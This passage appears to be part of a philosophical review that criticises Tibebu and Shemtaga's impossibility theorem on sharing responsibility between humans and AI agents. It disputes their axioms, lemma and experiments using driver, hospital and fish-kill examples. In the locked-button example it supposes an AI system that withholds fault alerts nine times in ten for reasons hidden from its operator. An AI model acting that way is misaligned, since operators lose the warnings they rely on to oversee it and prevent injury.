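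The theorem depends on technical assumptions about how AI agents mix approved and autonomous behaviour and about feedback loops settling down. The axioms and the lemma have more serious problems.

The axioms already conflict in cases without AI. Suppose a driver speeds past a school, with a one in a hundred chance of hitting a child, and hits one. Nobody else is involved, so by completeness the driver's share must be 1, but by the foreseeability bound it can't exceed 0.01. The same happens with any unlikely harm that one person causes alone. So the gap comes from treating the probability of a harm as a limit on somebody's share of responsibility for it, although these are different quantities, and not from autonomy or feedback loops.

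This also undermines the claim that the axioms can always be satisfied below the horizon. The proof of that claim assumes that the agents' probabilities add up to at least 1, and cites the NESS test as support. But the NESS test is about which conditions were sufficient for an outcome, and implies nothing about the sum of the agents' probabilities. For the hospital, Tibebu and Shemtaga calculate a total of 3 × 0.825 = 2.475, well above the required 1, but this is only an upper limit. If the harm is a rare misdiagnosis to which each of the three agents gives a probability of 0.02, the actual total is 0.06.

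The lemma fails too, as the locked button example shows. Suppose the system and the operator form a loop in which each sometimes reacts to the other, so that the horizon is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. When there is a fault, the operator would want an alert, but the system raises one only one time in ten. Otherwise it stays silent, for reasons hidden from everyone else. The system's score is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. According to the lemma, nobody in the loop can foresee the injury with a probability above 0.1. But an operator who doesn't press the button can be certain that the injury will happen. All the responsibility can therefore go to that operator without breaking the axioms.

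The lemma's proof is wrong because it treats a limit on how much information an agent has about the outcome as a limit on how probable the outcome is for that agent. Someone who knows nothing about a particular lottery ticket can still be almost certain that it will lose. In stit terms, if an agent's choice guarantees φ, the probability of φ given that choice is 1, however unpredictable everyone else is. So the lemma is false whenever an agent in a sufficiently autonomous loop is actively responsible for an outcome the lemma covers.

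Completeness is also open to question. When either company's load is enough to kill the fish, both are actively responsible, and the definition doesn't divide responsibility between them. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend completeness partly by citing joint and several liability, under which a court can hold each of several defendants liable for the whole harm. But that doctrine is a better argument against requiring shares to add up to 1, since two defendants who are each fully liable have shares totaling 2. Parker and colleagues' version of completeness avoids this problem because it requires only that somebody be responsible.

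Two further consequences are strange. First, adding agents makes it easier to assign all the responsibility, since a loop of two agents has a horizon of 0.5 and a loop of ten has one of 0.9. Porter and colleagues, like most people who write about complex systems, worry that the number of people involved makes it harder. Second, AI agents can hold shares of responsibility. Two of the three members of the hospital loop are software, so a division that satisfies every axiom may still give most of the responsibility to parties that can't be blamed, which is the problem Matthias raised.

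Tibebu and Shemtaga also ran experiments on 3,000 randomly generated groups and found a shortfall in exactly the cases the theorem predicts. But they calculated the shortfall from the theorem's formula, so the experiments couldn't have revealed a mistake in the lemma. They acknowledge that the experiments test only the model's internal consistency, and that nobody has yet measured these scores in real deployments.

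They also discuss ways around the result. The impossibility disappears if attributability requires only that the group as a whole affected the outcome. They plan to develop an account that assigns responsibility to coalitions, and stit logic already has the beginnings of one in [G]φ. In the locked-button example, the operator and the system together could always have guaranteed safety, even when neither could alone. But a group of one person and one machine can't answer for anything the person couldn't answer for alone, unless the group also includes the company behind the machine.
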